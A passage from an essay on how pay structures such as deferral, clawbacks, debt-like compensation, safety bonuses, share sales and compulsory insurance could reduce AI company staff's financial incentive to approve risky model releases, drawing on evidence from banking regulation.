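*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. A company could help them by publishing each case in which its directors overruled management, or declined to, once the commercial secrets involved were out of date.

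### Paying later and taking money back

Banks and their regulators have instead tried to make the loss larger, through deferral and clawbacks. Under deferral, a company holds back part of someone's pay and hands it over years later. A clawback lets the company recover pay after it discovers harm.

Both would change the result in the earlier example of a release that raises the share price by 10% but has a 20% chance of causing a scandal within three years. For someone with $1 million in shares, the average result depends on the terms:

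| Terms | Average result of the release |
|---|---|
| The employee can sell next month | Gain of $100,000 |
| The employee must hold the shares for three years | Loss of $40,000 |
| The employee can sell next month, but the company takes back all the money after a scandal | Loss of $120,000 |

Companies can also pay people in something closer to debt, such as a pension that the company may be unable to pay if it goes bankrupt. If a release had a 90% chance of doubling the share price and a 10% chance of bankrupting the company, someone with $1 million in shares would gain $800,000 on average, while someone owed a $1 million pension would lose $100,000 on average. A person with both would oppose the release only if the pension was worth more than eight times as much as the shares. To offset a founder's $28.9 billion in stock, Anthropic would have to owe that founder a pension of more than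 $230 billion.

None of these terms would change a selfish person's decision about a release that might kill everyone. They matter more if most people would survive. The selfish employee with $1 million would accept a 71% risk of a disaster that killed one person in ten. If the survivors would then take nine tenths of the employee's savings, the employee would accept only a 44% risk.

Deferral also has a drawback that banks worry about less. If employees lose deferred pay by resigning, a safety researcher has more reason to stay and keep quiet. A company could avoid this by letting shares vest immediately but banning their sale for five years, including for people who leave. Ruth, the hypothetical safety researcher with $3 million in unvested units, would then keep all her shares if she resigned in protest, but would still lose money if a dangerous release later hurt the company.

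### Evidence from banks

Since 2011, European Union rules have required banks to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks. Since 2014, the rules have also limited a bonus to one year's fixed pay, or two years' if shareholders agree. *Compensation regulation in banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) found that banks offset this limit by raising fixed pay. The researchers found no reduction in risk-taking, although they call this evidence only suggestive.

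A banker who used to receive a €1 million salary and a €2 million bonus could now receive €1.5 million of each. The total is the same, but the bank has €500,000 less to withhold if the banker's decisions turn out badly.

Deferral seems to have worked better in Britain. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) compared British banks with companies that a new pay code did not cover. After the code took effect, the banks contributed less to the risk of a financial crisis, but more of their chief executives left voluntarily. Regulators were tightening other banking rules in the same period, which may explain part of the fall in risk.

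*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) uses a model to suggest that moderate deferral of pay reliably makes bank managers more careful if they have good enough offers elsewhere. The bank must pay such managers generously anyway, so it can make the extra pay depend on results. Very long deferral backfires because incentive pay becomes so expensive that the bank offers weaker incentives. AI researchers have excellent offers elsewhere, so a delay of a few years might work for them.

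American regulators drafted rules for deferring pay at large banks in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither version, so most of the US evidence concerns pay that banks chose themselves. In *Inside debt, bank default risk, and performance during the crisis*, Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found that banks whose chief executives held more pensions and deferred pay relative to their shares in 2006 were less likely to default and did better in the crisis. Cautious banks may have preferred to pay this way, however, so the pay itself may not have caused the difference.

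Clawbacks can recover large sums, but it's less clear that they prevent harm. Wells Fargo cancelled or took back about $69 million of pay from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, after staff opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. The bank already had clawback policies when those accounts were opened. A clawback that covers only one kind of misconduct can also encourage other kinds. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that companies with clawbacks for misstated financial reports manipulated their accounting less, but were more likely to alter real spending to reach profit targets.

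When Anthropic listed its shares, it became subject to a clawback rule that US exchanges impose, which requires companies to recover executrives' pay if it was based on incorrect financial results. Harm from a dangerous model doesn't trigger the rule, and the rule doesn't cover shares that vest simply because someone stayed at the company, so it would have almost no effect on the founders' fortunes.

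### Bonuses for safety

A company could also pay people more when its models are safe. Lena, the hypothetical recent hire with $2.8 million in stock, would lose about $250,000 if a pause lowered the price by 9%, so a bonus of that size would cancel her financial reason to oppose the pause. Omar, the early hire, would need a bonus of about $5 million, and a founder would need $2.6 billion.

Deciding what to reward is harder. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. Transocean, which owned the rig, told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its usual measures. It paid executives safety bonuses, which they later donated to victims' families. The measures relied heavily on how often people got hurt, and the rate of small accidents is a poor guide to the risk of a rare explosion.

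An AI company that rewarded staff for having no incidents could make the same mistake, and would give them a reason not to report incidents. Rewarding people for finding serious flaws before a release would be better. Such a bonus could help even against the risk of extinction, because the company would pay it before any catastrophe. Some researchers might exaggerate what they found, so someone without a financial stake would have to check their findings.

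### Stepping aside, selling and disclosing

Recusal works best when only a few people have a conflict, as when Altman stayed out of OpenAI's talks with Helion. Nearly everyone at an AI company has a stake in a major release. If they all stepped aside, outsiders would have to decide, so recusal is useful mainly where a body such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee has the power to do so.

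US federal officials must generally either stay out of decisions that affect their own investments or sell those investments. If they have to sell, they can postpone tax on the gains. Some AI investors have given up their stakes voluntarily. For example, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. A spokesperson cited by Pollard said they wanted to avoid profiting personally.

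Anthropic's founders could sell all but 2% of their shares without losing their say over the Class F vote. Each founder's remaining shares would be worth about $580 million at the December price, and a 9% fall in that price would cost each of them $52 million instead of $2.6 billion. Selling is the most practical way to reduce the largest stakes in the company, but it would take years because the seven founders would have to sell about 1.6 billion shares, far more than the 980 million in Anthropic's record IPO.

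Publishing the holdings of founders and staff would not change what they gain from a model's release, and in experiments disclosure sometimes made biased advice worse. But it could help directors decide whom to ask for a second opinion. US law requires directors and senior executives of listed companies to report their share trades within two business days, but it does not require this of the researchers who write a model's risk assessment. A company could publish the approximate holdings of everyone who signs a risk assessment, without giving their names.

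### Compulsory insurance

In 2025, Trout proposed another approach, changing the company's costs instead of anyone's pay. A law would require a few major AI developers to carry insurance against catastrophic accidents that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual that the developers owned together, and it could not be one that belonged to a single developer. The insurer would have a reason to inspect their precautions and could charge careless companies more.

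If a release raised the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 1% to 3%, a fair annual insurance premium would rise from $200 million to $600 million, and the company would start paying the difference before anything went wrong. The effect on one person would be small, since an Anthropic founder's share of the extra $400 million would be about $5 million. Insurance is less suited to extinction, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim for it and so has no financial reason to charge for the risk. Insurance would reduce that risk only if the precautions against it also prevented smaller accidents.

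### Which changes could one company make alone?

A company that makes its pay less attractive may lose staff to rivals that don't.

| Change | If the catastrophe would kill everyone | If rivals keep their usual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Low profit cap | Reduces the reason to gamble | Staff can leave for uncapped shares |
| Founders keep only a fixed sum | Reduces the reason to gamble, if they keep the promise | Little effect on hiring |
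| People without shares decide on releases | Helps if they have enough information and authority | Little effect on hiring |
| Deferral | Little effect | Rivals can offer money sooner |
| Clawback | No effect | Rivals can offer pay that is safe from recovery |
| Debt-like pay | No effect | Staff can leave for a chance of bigger gains |
| Bonuses for finding flaws | Could help before a release | Makes the job more attractive |
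| Founders sell most of their shares | Reduces the reason to gamble | Little effect on hiring, though staff may lose confidence |

Rival companies can also undo the effect of deferred pay by replacing what a new employee forfeits by leaving their old job. Banks did this so often that British regulators changed the rules in 2017. Under the new rules, a banker could lose the replacement pay if the old employer later found misconduct, but no such rule covers AI researchers.

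Competition for staff is a poor reason to keep founders' stakes unchanged, because no rival would offer an Anthropic founder $28.9 billion to leave. Founders could sell shares or promise to keep only a fixed sum without making it harder to recruit anyone.

For staff, a rule that applied across AI companies would work better than a change at one company. The companies can't safely write that rule themselves, because US antitrust law forbids employers to agree on limits to pay. In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle claims that they had agreed not to recruit each other's employees. An industry-wide limit on AI researchers' equity would therefore need a law, and researchers could still move to a company in a country without one.
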